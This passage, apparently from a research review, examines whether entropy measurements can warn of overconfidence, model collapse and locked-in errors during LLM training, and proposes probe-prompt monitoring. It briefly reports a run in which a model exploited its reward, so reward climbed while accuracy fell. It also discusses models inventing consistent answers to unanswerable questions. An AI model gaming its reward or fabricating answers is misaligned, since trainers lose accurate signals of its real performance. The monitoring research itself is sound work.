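A fall in entropy raises implied confidence almost by definition, but miscalibration also depends on accuracy. Jin and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a causal test because they directly changed the pressure on entropy. It provides evidence that this pressure affects token probabilities, but it doesn't show how much calibration would change if accuracy stayed the same.

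The evidence suggests that entropy loss isn't the main cause of overconfidence in the probabilities models state. In the random-outcome experiments, a perfectly trained model would report the true probability every time, with zero token entropy and perfect calibration. GRPO failed because it settled on the wrong probability. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) argues that the uncertainty signal already exists in the pretrained model, and that calibration training mainly changes how the model turns it into a stated confidence. In the fine-tuning rounds described earlier, one method halved entropy with almost no calibration drift.

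Low entropy can, however, make overconfidence harder to correct. Wang and colleagues found that before reinforcement learning, three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. During RLCR training of Qwen3-8B, the entropy of the confidence tokens stayed low. ECE fell because the model's average confidence moved closer to its accuracy, but AUROC did not improve, so its stated confidence was no better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

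Their explanation is that a model rarely learns from confidence levels it rarely states. Suppose an answer is right 60% of the time, and the model states 95% in 99 of 100 responses and 60% in the other one. Under the Brier reward, the plain policy gradient raises the logit for 60% about 25 times more slowly than if the model stated both numbers equally often. About 92% of groups of eight responses would contain no report of 60%. Starting from CalibSFT, which spreads out the stated confidences, raised RLCR's AUROC on maths from 0.824 to 0.863. But CalibSFT also trains the model on which responses were right, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the extra variety.

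## Does entropy on unlabeled prompts warn of lock-in?

A trainer can measure entropy on any prompts without knowing the answers, which makes it an attractive way to detect lock-in. A useful warning must come before the damage, not occur in healthy runs, and add information to the metrics that trainers already log, such as reward, response length and loss on real text. Entropy has given some advance warning in a few small experiments, but it also falls in many healthy runs, and simpler measurements often work just as well.

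### Entropy before a collapse in perplexity

*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) makes the most direct case for an early warning. Zhang trained a small transformer on TinyStories, a dataset of short, simple stories, then trained later generations on an increasing share of model-written text, from 25% in generation 1 to 100% from generation 4 onward. After each generation, Zhang measured perplexity on held-out text and the average token entropy on 2,000 fixed prompts, which the paper calls anchor entropy.

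The warning fires in the first generation where anchor entropy is below half its starting value. Perplexity counts as collapsed once it exceeds five times its lowest value so far and never recovers. Over five runs with different random seeds, the median warning came in generation 4 and the median collapse in generation 6. Zhang reports that the warning came first in every run.

The published quartiles don't fit that last claim. The lower and upper quartiles are generations 4 and 6 for the warning, but both are generation 6 for the collapse. With five runs and any of the usual ways to compute quartiles, at least one warning must have come no earlier than the collapse. When entropy alone was ambiguous, Zhang also used the change in the model's internal representations between generations.

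The training schedule may explain the timing. Generation 4 was the first to train only on generated text, so a trainer who knew the schedule could have expected trouble then without measuring entropy. Every run without a controller followed the same schedule, so the experiment can't show how much measuring entropy adds to knowing the schedule.

Zhang also tested whether a late rescue is harder than an early one. Zhang took four checkpoints from one run and trained each on generated text mixed with a little real text. The table gives the perplexity after each rescue.

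| Checkpoint | 0.5% real text, 400 steps | 2% real text, 800 steps | 10% real text, 1,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
| Generation 4 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
| Generation 6 | 92.0 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| Generation 8 | 123.9 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

With the smallest budget, the two later checkpoints recovered much less well, so acting by generation 4 would have helped. But the table doesn't show that recovery gets harder before the damage becomes visible, as Zhang also claims. The generation 4 checkpoint recovered better than the generation 2 checkpoint with every budget, and recovery first got harder at generation 6, the median generation of collapse. With the largest budget, all four checkpoints ended at similar perplexities.

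### The halving rule on GPT-2

Zhang repeated the loop on Wikipedia text with GPT-2 (124 million parameters). One run had no protection, another always included 10% real text, and a third used a controller that reduced the share of generated text as entropy fell. Entropy started at 3.48 nats, so the halving rule triggers below 1.74 nats.

| Generation | No protection: entropy | Perplexity | 10% real text: entropy | Perplexity | Controller: entropy | Perplexity |
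|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 | 3.07 | 25.7 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 | 2.80 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 | 2.63 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 | 2.51 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 74.7 | 1.79 | 33.6 | 2.56 | 20.9 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 | 2.55 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 | 2.46 | 21.0 |

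Without protection, the rule fires at generation 4, three generations before perplexity passes five times its minimum, Zhang's definition of collapse, at generation 7. But by generation 4 perplexity has already more than doubled, from its minimum of 23.0 to 50.1. The lead is long mostly because Zhang's definition requires such a large rise.

With 10% real text, the rule fires at generation 2, when entropy is 1.69 nats. Perplexity never passes 34.0 and later falls to 29.7, so this is a false alarm.

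An alarm based on perplexity alone does better on this table than the halving rule, which warns no earlier and adds a false alarm. If the perplexity alarm fires when perplexity reaches twice its lowest value so far, it goes off at generation 4 in the run without protection and never in the other two. That threshold is easy to choose after seeing the results, so it may not work elsewhere.

Zhang argues that perplexity can hide important differences between models. For example, perplexity in the unprotected run is about 25 in both generation 1 and generation 3, while entropy falls from 3.07 to 2.12 nats. A trainer can't tell these generations apart from a single perplexity reading, but the whole curve shows that perplexity is falling at one and rising at the other. A single entropy reading can be just as ambiguous, since the unprotected run is about to get much worse at 2.12 nats, while the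 run with 10% real text is recovering at 2.21 nats.

In a separate test on image classification, Zhang again found that entropy fell before performance visibly declined. The model trained on its own predicted labels, which Zhang had sharpened with a temperature of 0.1. This turns a 60/40 prediction into about 98/2, so the procedure itself pushes entropy down early.

By contrast, *Entropy Collapse* (2025) proves that collapse is abrupt for one class of mathematical models and concludes that entropy-based warnings don't apply within that class. It argues that abrupt transitions lack critical slowing down, the increasingly slow recovery from small disturbances that can precede a gradual tipping point. But average entropy, which Zhang measured, could still fall steadily without that signal. In the unprotected GPT-2 run, entropy fell for two generations while perplexity was still improving. It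 also fell this way under the controller, where perplexity stayed low, so an early fall alone didn't predict collapse.

### Does a controller need the entropy signal?

Zhang's controller computes a trust score from the entropy H of the previous generation and the starting entropy H₀:

trust = (H / H₀)², held between 0.2 and 1.

If entropy has fallen to 70% of its starting value, trust is 0.49. The controller then scales down the planned share of generated text. The next table compares the controller with other ways to set that share on TinyStories, averaged over the runs.

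| How Zhang set the share of generated text | Average share | Final entropy | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned schedule, no controller | 0.89 | 0.32 | About 190 million |
| Entropy-driven controller | 0.27 | 2.10 | 11.9 |
| Random schedule | 0.29 | 2.06 | 11.6 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.14 | 13.7 |
| Fixed at 0.27 | 0.27 | 2.11 | 10.9 |

All four alternatives to the planned schedule prevented collapse. The random schedule roughly matched the controller, although its results varied more between runs. A fixed share of 0.27 did slightly better. The benefit therefore seems to come from training on less generated text, not from responding to entropy.

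Zhang points out that the value of 0.27 came from the controller's average, which a trainer wouldn't know in advance, and that a controller could adapt if data quality changed. That is a reasonable argument for a controller, but these experiments don't test changing conditions. A fixed share of 0.5 also prevented collapse without using the controller's average.

### False alarms in reinforcement learning

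The halving rule would trigger an alarm in many successful reinforcement learning runs. In Jin and colleagues' single-update run, for example, entropy fell by about two thirds while average accuracy and pass@64 on maths rose. A useful alarm for reinforcement learning therefore has to distinguish harmful falls in entropy from ordinary ones.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* proposes a two-stage alarm. The first stage flags a checkpoint before reinforcement learning if the entropy of the first response token, averaged over a set of prompts, is below 0.18 nats. The second stage flags a run if the lowest entropy among five prompts falls by more than half between training steps 10 and 150. The table shows the Qwen2.5-Coder-3B checkpoints used to set these thresholds. Entropy comes from one seed, and the best pass@10 is averaged over three.

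| Passes of supervised fine-tuning | Entropy before training | Fall by step 150 | Flagged before training | Flagged at step 150 | Best pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.249 | 24% | No | No | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 44% | Yes | No | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.137 | 56% | Yes | Yes | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.192 | 28% | No | No | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 64% | Yes | Yes | 0.481 |

Both stages catch the worst checkpoint and miss the second worst. The first stage also flags the checkpoint with 1.9 passes, which the paper recommends because it had the highest pass@10 in a larger evaluation after training. Averaging entropy over three seeds would catch the checkpoint with 3.8 passes, but would flag every checkpoint except the first.

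The second stage comes late for the worst checkpoint, whose pass@10 peaked at the first evaluation, at step 50. Stopping the run at step 150 would still save 62.5% of the planned training steps.

Entropy also adds little to what the trainer already knows. The number of fine-tuning passes ranks the five average results perfectly. Across the 15 individual runs, entropy correlated at 0.69 with the best pass@10, while pass@1 before training had a slightly stronger correlation of −0.75. The relationship with pass@1 reversed for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, where models that started with higher scores also finished with higher scores.

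All four DeepSeek checkpoints improved slightly, and none had an average entropy below the 0.18 threshold, so the threshold correctly gave no warning. But the lowest average was only 0.185 nats, and the published spread implies that at least one of that checkpoint's three seeds was below the threshold.

High entropy can also hide a failure. When the researchers used label smoothing to raise the entropy of the Qwen checkpoint with 5.8 passes, its best pass@10 dropped from 0.527 to 0.214. Label smoothing spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, whether or not the extra options lead to correct solutions.

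Other signals may be more useful when a model exploits its reward. In one of Verma's runs, reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. For that symptom, the troubleshooting guide in *What Broke & Why* recommends checking the parts of the reward and auditing the model's behaviour. It recommends looking at entropy, reward spread and response length for a different symptom, in which entropy collapses and then explodes.

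### Six objectives with different entropy curves

In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) tested whether entropy can rank training runs by accuracy. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on the same 8,000 problems with six objectives, including two newer GRPO variants, EP-GRPO and GTPO. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks and pass@64 on MATH500. "Methods kept" is the effective number of distinct correct solution methods after training, as a percentage of the number before.

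| Objective | 3B accuracy | 3B pass@64 | 3B methods kept | 7B accuracy | 7B pass@64 | 7B methods kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.1% | 92.8% | 100% | 19.5% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 24.4% | 93.0% | 94.2% | 31.7% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 24.4% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 33.4% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 27.8% | 93.2% | 96.0% | 28.6% | – | 93.5% |
| KL-Cov | 23.4% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 35.7% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
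| EP-GRPO | 22.8% | 93.2% | 99.9% | 31.0% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 24.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% | 31.4% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

Methods with higher entropy weren't always more accurate. On the 3B model, Clip-Cov had the highest accuracy but one of the lowest final entropies. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training but was less accurate on that model, although it was the most accurate on the 7B model.

Part of this mismatch is probably noise, because each objective had only one run per model and some of the benchmarks are very small. Clip-Cov's lead over GRPO on the 3B model comes largely from two more correct answers on AIME 2024, one more on AIME 2025 and three more on AMC 2023, which are too few for any metric to predict the ranking reliably.

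GTPO gives stronger evidence. Its entropy was close to zero a quarter of the way through training, yet it raised accuracy on MATH500 from 48.6% to 61.0% for the 3B model and from 36.0% to 71.0% for the 7B model. But it also had the lowest pass@64 and kept the fewest solution methods at both sizes. An alarm for very low entropy would therefore have correctly signaled lost diversity, even though average accuracy rose. The link between low entropy and lost diversity isn't reliable either, because Clip-Cov's 3B run ended with low entropy and a slightly higher pass@64 than before training.

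In the 7B run with Clip-Cov, MATH500 accuracy later fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, although the paper's main table gives 72.8% for the step-3,600 checkpoint. Over the same period, responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with an answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Yu and colleagues conclude that trainers need to read entropy alongside response length, reward variance and how responses end.

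### Splitting entropy by outcome

Yu and colleagues propose measuring entropy separately for right and wrong responses. If p is the share of right responses to a prompt, then

policy entropy = p × entropy in right responses + (1 − p) × entropy in wrong responses.

Suppose half the responses are right, and average entropy is 0.2 nats in right responses and 0.4 in wrong ones. Policy entropy is then 0.30. If training raises the share of right responses to 0.8 without changing either group's entropy, policy entropy falls to 0.24. It falls by the same amount if the share stays at one half and the two entropies drop to 0.16 and 0.32. Policy entropy therefore can't be used to tell whether the model has learned to solve the problem or has only become more certain.

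The split can tell these cases apart, but it requires a checker. Yu and colleagues also grouped correct responses by solution method, which requires judging whether each solution is valid and which method it uses. They used a model to make these judgements and had people audit them.

Measurements by Yu and colleagues suggest some link between entropy and errors. Wrong responses had higher average token entropy than right ones in all 12 trained models. To check whether harder questions explained this, they compared responses to the same question and found a clear difference in 10 of the 12. The two exceptions were the GTPO models, whose entropy had fallen almost to zero.

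But that comparison covers only questions with at least eight right and eight wrong responses. It leaves out any question to which the model nearly always gives the same wrong answer, so it can't show whether entropy would reveal lock-in.

Yu and colleagues also used the covariance between log-probabilities and measured logit changes to predict whether entropy would rise or fall between successive checkpoints, and they were right in 42 of 44 comparisons. Earlier tests that estimated the logit changes from advantages had found little correlation. The general covariance formula therefore works well when the logit changes are known, but it can't show whether the narrowing is useful.

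### Entropy on the prompt itself

Prompt entropy takes less compute to measure, because it requires only one pass through the question and no sampled response. Jin and colleagues found that maths training lowered prompt entropy more on maths prompts than on instruction-following ones. They also found that it tracked accuracy only weakly throughout training, so it didn't become a better guide as the model narrowed.

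Prompt entropy can still show how far sharpening has spread. The prompts stay fixed, so a fall in their entropy can't come from the model writing shorter or more repetitive responses. If entropy falls on prompts from another domain, training has changed the model's predictions there too, though the fall doesn't show whether they got better or worse.

### Why entropy can't identify an error

Entropy, agreement and stated confidence depend only on the model and its prompts, while accuracy also depends on the correct answers. If the same prompts were scored with two answer keys, one that matches the model's usual answers and one that doesn't, these measurements would be the same for both, but accuracy would be near 100% with the first key and near zero with the second. No rule that uses only these measurements can correctly determine whether the model is accurate in both cases. Similarly, the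 earlier majority-vote example looked the same whether 56 or 54 was winning.

Two of the small majority-reward runs by He and colleagues come close to this comparison. One used 32 random problems, and the other used 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong. Agreement rose in both runs, and the reward based on true answers stayed high in the run on random problems.

Real answer keys aren't arbitrary, and confident answers are often more likely to be right. A trainer can measure this relation on labeled prompts and assume it also holds on unlabeled ones. But training can weaken it, as when the majority reward raised agreement on large datasets while accuracy fell. The assumption is therefore least reliable in runs that are going wrong, which are the ones a trainer needs to be warned about.

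*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier methods for treating wrong majority labels as a fixed problem instead of studying how they get worse during training. Tracking a model over time can show that its answers are changing or narrowing, but identifying the point where correct answers disappear requires knowing which answers are correct. Taking more samples doesn't remove that requirement, because it reduces only sampling noise, the first of the two voting errors that Wang and colleagues distinguish.

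Calibration can't be measured from unlabeled prompts alone either. A model with 99% confidence in every answer has an expected calibration error of 0.01 if all the answers are right and 0.99 if all are wrong. Without labels, a researcher has to assume something about the model's accuracy. Entropy matching, for example, assumes that accuracy has stayed about the same since the model was last calibrated.

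### What a fall can still establish

A fall in answer entropy can show that a model is losing the ability to change its answer by training on its own samples. The table shows this for a prompt with two possible answers and eight rollouts, with ties broken at random. The figures can be calculated without knowing which answer is right.

| Share of the more common answer | Answer entropy | Chance that all eight agree | Chance that the less common answer wins the vote |
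|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 nats | 2% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.33 nats | 43% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 0.06 nats | 92% | About 1 in 3 million |

Training with a majority reward rarely changes the leading answer once that answer's share reaches 90%, and almost never does at 99%, unless updates on other prompts change it.

When a checker scores the answers, answer entropy can also show how often a prompt still produces a learning signal. If 95% of the answers to a prompt are the same, the success rate is either 95% or at most 5%. Either way, at least 66% of groups of eight rollouts have identical rewards and produce no update. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* calculates that, for a model that is usually wrong, more than half of groups produce no update once the success rate falls below 8.3% with eight rollouts, or 4.2% with 16. Doubling the number of rollouts roughly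 halves the threshold, so it helps only a little if correct answers have become very rare.

High answer entropy is more conclusive than low answer entropy, because a model that still gives several different answers to a prompt isn't locked in on that prompt, whatever the correct answer is. High token entropy doesn't rule out lock-in, because the text can vary while the answer stays the same. A trainer who can check only a few answers for lock-in should therefore start with the prompts where all the samples now give the same answer.

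## Choosing prompts on which falling entropy means lock-in

On ordinary questions, entropy falls both when a model learns the right answers and when it settles on wrong ones. A trainer can avoid part of this ambiguity by choosing prompts on which correct learning wouldn't lower entropy. For example, if a user asks the model to simulate a fair coin flip, nothing it learns could make heads a better answer than tails. It should keep giving each about half the time, which is an answer entropy of about 0.69 nats. If that entropy falls during training, something other than correct learning caused it.

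Evidence supports only part of this design. Several groups have shown that post-training (the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining) narrows the range of answers a model gives to requests for random choices and to open-ended tasks. None of them tested whether this narrowing predicts entrenched errors on other questions. The evidence is weaker for ambiguous questions and only indirect for unanswerable ones. The choice of prompt groups, the interpretation of their patterns and the monitoring table below are therefore reasoned proposals.

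### Random choices with known odds

A typical prompt is "Choose A or B at random, with a 70% chance of A. Reply with only the letter." A model that does this correctly has an answer entropy of 0.61 nats. But a model that picks A 30% of the time has the same entropy, so a trainer should also measure total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the target. Entropy can also fall because a model is learning correctly. If a model starts at 50/50 and learns to sample at 70/30, its entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.61 nats and its distance from the target falls from 0.2 to zero.

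In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probability of every possible answer when a model picks a random integer from 1 to 30. A uniform choice has an entropy of 3.40 nats. In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model was further from uniform than the base model, though by very different amounts.

| Model | Entropy, base | Entropy, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
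| Gemma-3-4B | 3.35 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.73 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.36 | 1.87 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.37 | 2.60 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 3.34 | 3.19 |

The base and tuned models received different prompts, which could explain some of the gap. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, avoided this problem by keeping the prompt fixed and gradually adding the weight changes from tuning. The average distance from five target distributions rose from 0.236 in base OLMo-2 to 0.317 with the full change from supervised fine-tuning, and to 0.410 when they increased that change by a quarter. The distance also grew at every later stage among the released OLMo-2 checkpoints, reaching 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

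Asking the model to describe the odds is no substitute for sampling. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to sample from a 70/30 distribution, it gave the same answer in all 200 calls, even though it gave the correct probabilities when asked to describe the distribution.

Falling entropy on these prompts doesn't by itself indicate new errors, because instruction tuning narrows the answers of many useful models. A model may also have no entropy left to lose. After tuning, Gemma-3-4B answers 17 almost every time, so this prompt couldn't show further narrowing. A trainer should keep only prompts on which the starting model still varies its answers.

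### Chance events

The prompt "Roll a six-sided die and report the result" should produce answers with an entropy of 1.79 nats. Small changes in wording can turn such a prompt into a question with one best answer. For a bag of seven red marbles and three blue ones, a prompt to predict the next draw should always produce the answer "red", while a prompt to simulate the draw should produce "red" 70% of the time. A question about the probability of drawing red also has one right answer, as do the probability forecasting tasks on which Bereket and Leskovec trained models.

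Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek on ten chance events and random picks. Both models answered heads to every coin flip and 4 to every die roll. Adding "fair" to the die prompt raised GPT-4.1's entropy from 0.19 to 0.31 nats but lowered DeepSeek's from 0.86 to 0.80. With only five samples per version, small differences mean little. DeepSeek's reported probabilities for its die answers, 0.30 and 0.59, are also hard to reconcile with its ten identical rolls, which they would produce only about once in 5,600 attempts.

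That study didn't compare models before and after post-training, but Jang and colleagues did, and their tests included a fair coin. Their distances imply a split of about 55/45 for base Llama-3.1-8B and 91/9 for the instruction-tuned version, a fall in entropy from 0.69 to 0.30 nats. But tuning brought the same model closer to the target when the target was a 70/30 split.

### Ambiguous and underspecified questions

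In the question "What is the population of Georgia?", "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state. A model that answers directly might sometimes choose one and sometimes the other, with an entropy of up to 0.69 nats, but it could reasonably favour the more common meaning. Because there is no exact target for the entropy, the trainer has to compare later rounds with the starting model.

The closest evidence comes from Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, whose prompts include underspecified requests such as "List a capital city in Africa". They sampled ten responses per prompt and grouped those that would be equally useful to a reader. Across all prompt types, 16 of 20 models averaged fewer than four distinct responses, and eight human writers produced more variety than most models. But the benchmark tests finished models, so it doesn't show how each model changed during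 training. More varied responses also aren't necessarily better. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 6.7 distinct responses and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 5.2, but the 1B model scored lower on the benchmark's combined measure of novelty and quality.

Ambiguous prompts mislead when a model learns to ask which Georgia the user means. That is an improvement, but it lowers entropy because most responses now fall into one group. If c is the share of responses that ask for clarification, and h(c) is the entropy of the choice between asking and answering, then

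entropy over all outcomes = h(c) + (1 − c) × entropy among direct answers.

Suppose a model's direct answers stay evenly split between the two Georgias while c rises from 10% to 90%. Entropy over all outcomes falls from 0.95 to 0.39 nats, but entropy among the direct answers stays at 0.69. A trainer should record c and the entropy among direct answers separately, and put responses that cover both meanings in their own category.

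### Unanswerable questions

A model has no way to answer "How many coins are in my left pocket?" and should say so every time. Counting a refusal as one outcome, the ideal entropy is therefore zero. A fall in entropy is good if the model is learning to decline, but bad if it is settling on a number such as "seven". Unlike an ordinary question, this one needs no answer key, because any specific number is unsupported.

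The trainer should track the share of responses that invent an answer and the entropy of those invented answers. If the share rises and the entropy falls, the model is becoming more consistent on questions it doesn't have the information to answer.

A reward for correctness alone could plausibly teach a model to keep inventing the same answer to an unanswerable question. On an ordinary training question, "I don't know" gets no reward, while a guess is sometimes right. Training therefore favours guessing, and because the model uses the same weights for every question, it may start guessing on unanswerable ones too. The closest evidence comes from Damani and colleagues, who trained a model on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. Its stated confidence appeared to rise, but they didn't test whether it kept inventing the same answer.

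A model that declines everything would also look healthy on these prompts, so the trainer must check how often it declines ordinary questions.

### Open tasks with many good answers

There is no correct entropy for responses to "Write a metaphor about time", but a model that can write many good metaphors should keep producing several of them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and sampled 50 responses to each request from each model. They measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8.

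In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of response pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas still exceeded that threshold of 0.8. Pairs from the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after accounting for this baseline.

Counting ideas is more direct. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of 750 responses compared time to, and 80.5% compared it to a river. The effective number of comparisons, the exponential of their entropy, was 6.2. It dropped to 1.9 when they kept only responses that gave a single metaphor, because some models had listed several. A trainer should therefore ask for exactly one idea.

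Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the diversity of Olmo 3's outputs across its training stages, using 15 tasks, many of them open-ended. The table gives the change in diversity of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse responses.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
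|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (trained to reason step by step) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (trained on broader data) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning alone removed little diversity on these open tasks, so steady entropy on them doesn't rule out lock-in on the maths or coding problems that a model trains on.

Outputs can also improve as they become less varied. On story writing, Think and Instruct lost most of their variety, but a model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. On tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost variety was errors. When only correct responses were compared, 83% of the narrowing remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% on a coding test.

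### Ordinary questions for comparison

The comparison group should contain ordinary questions that have known answers and don't appear in training. Some should come from the training domain and some from outside it, so that a trainer can see how far narrowing has spread. The group also has to be large. Yu and colleagues used a fixed set of 200 questions, but a given model gave enough right and wrong responses for a comparison within the same question on only 40 to 57 of them.

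The proposed interpretations are as follows.

| Ordinary questions | Probe prompts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy falls, accuracy rises | Steady | The model is learning the answers |
| Entropy falls, accuracy doesn't rise | Steady | Narrowing limited to certain questions, perhaps on wrong answers |
| Entropy falls, accuracy rises | Narrower | Learning combined with general sharpening |
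| Entropy falls, accuracy doesn't rise | Narrower | General sharpening and a high risk of lock-in |
| Little change | Narrower in one group only | A new habit of style or format |

Steady entropy on probe prompts doesn't rule out lock-in. A model can lock in errors on its training problems while improving elsewhere, as in the 32-problem run by He and colleagues, and entropy on random-choice prompts might not change at all in such a run.

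### Measuring the same thing every round

Answer entropy suits these prompts better than token entropy because diversity of wording and diversity of meaning can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues found that in Think's stories, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Grouping longer answers by meaning requires a model, and the one in NoveltyBench agreed with people on only 79% of pairs. The trainer should use the same grouping model every round so that its errors don't change between measurements.

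For short answers, the trainer can avoid sampling error by calculating the probabilities directly. Ansari multiplies the probabilities of a number's tokens by the probability that the model then stops. Without that last factor, the probability of "1" would include answers such as "17". The total probability of all valid answers is also worth recording, because the entropy may describe only a small part of the model's behaviour. In one test of Qwen3-0.6B, only 15% of responses were bare numbers in the requested range. If a model reasons before answering, the trainer instead has to sample complete responses and group only the final answers.

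A trainer can store responses from the starting model as fixed prefixes and measure every later model's token entropy on them, much as Zhang measured entropy on fixed prompts. Changes in response length can't affect this measurement, but later models might never write such text. The trainer can also measure entropy on fresh samples, which reflect the model's current behavior, but then the contexts change along with the model. Using both measurements helps to separate a change in the model's token distribution in a given context from a change in what it writes.

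The decoding settings and prompt wording must also stay fixed. A temperature of 1 with no top-p limit gives the model's own distribution. In one of Ansari's tests at a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.95 left Qwen3-0.6B with five possible integers on one machine and 11 on another. Without the limit, all 30 remained possible on both machines. Wording can matter just as much. In an ordinary chat, Qwen3-1.7B's most likely integer was 12, with a probability of 0.81. When Ansari started the reply with "Answer: ", the most likely integer became 15, with a probability of 0.99.

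If a trainer uses several wordings of a prompt, they should calculate entropy for each one separately and then average the results. Otherwise, a model that always gives A for one wording and B for another would appear to choose between A and B at random, with equal odds. The trainer should also keep length limits the same and count cut-off responses separately.

### How many samples are enough?

Ten samples can't reliably distinguish a 50/50 split from 70/30. A model with a true 50/50 split gives the same answer seven or more times in 34% of sets of ten. The table shows a test that flags a model when one answer becomes too common, with thresholds that keep false alarms below 5%.

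| Samples | Flag if one answer appears at least | Chance of flagging 50/50 | Chance of flagging 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 times | 2% | 15% |
| 20 | 15 times | 4% | 42% |
| 50 | 33 times | 3% | 78% |
| 100 | 61 times | 4% | 98% |

About 50 samples per prompt are therefore enough to compare a model with a known 50/50 target. Comparing two checkpoints takes more, because both estimates contain sampling error. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50/50 to 70/30, the trainer needs about 93 samples from each checkpoint.

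Entropy calculated from a few samples is also too low on average. Eight samples from a fair coin give an average of 0.63 nats, close to the true entropy of a 70/30 split. The number of samples should therefore stay the same every round. Averaging over 20 different two-way prompts gives a more precise result, but the trainer still has to calculate entropy separately for each prompt.

### Four rounds of monitoring

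The figures below are invented and describe a model that trains on its own majority answers. The trainer uses 20 prompts per probe group, 100 samples per prompt, and a larger set of ordinary questions. Entropies are in nats.

| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips: answer entropy | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Ambiguous: entropy over all outcomes | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
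| Ambiguous: share asking for clarification | 30% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Ambiguous: entropy among direct answers | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Unanswerable: share inventing an answer | 30% | 28% | 25% | 45% | 70% |
| Unanswerable: entropy among inventions | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Open tasks: effective number of ideas | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Ordinary questions: answer entropy | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
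| Ordinary questions: accuracy | 52% | 58% | 62% | 62% | 61% |

The first two rounds look like healthy learning. Entropy on ordinary questions falls while accuracy rises, and entropy on the coin flips drops by only 0.01 nats, which is within sampling error. Entropy over all outcomes on ambiguous questions falls sharply, but only because the model asks for clarification more often.

In round 3, accuracy stops rising, and the model's answers narrow on all four probe groups at once. The coin-flip entropy matches a split of about 86/14. The model also invents answers to unanswerable questions more often, and the invented answers agree with each other more. The overall entropy on ambiguous questions gives almost no warning of this, because it falls much less than in round 2.

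The trainer should first repeat the measurements on the saved round 2 and round 3 models to rule out a change in software or settings. If the difference remains, the safest response is to stop training and return to the round 2 model. The trainer should then check the unanimous answers to the training prompts against an outside source, because the table doesn't show which are wrong. Round 4 adds evidence, but a trainer who waited for it would have trained for another round on increasingly uniform answers.

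If only the coin flips had narrowed, a new preference for the word "heads" would be a more likely explanation than general lock-in.

### Contamination and training against the probe

The probe loses its value if its prompts, or close copies, enter the training data. Karouzos and colleagues searched Olmo 3's post-training data for 13-token sequences that also appeared in their test sets. Nine of the 15 tasks overlapped by at most 2%, but the other six overlapped by between 7% and 30%. Well-known requests, such as picking a number from 1 to 10, are especially likely to appear in training data. New prompts with unusual labels are safer, and a trainer can search for them in every new batch, including text the model generated.

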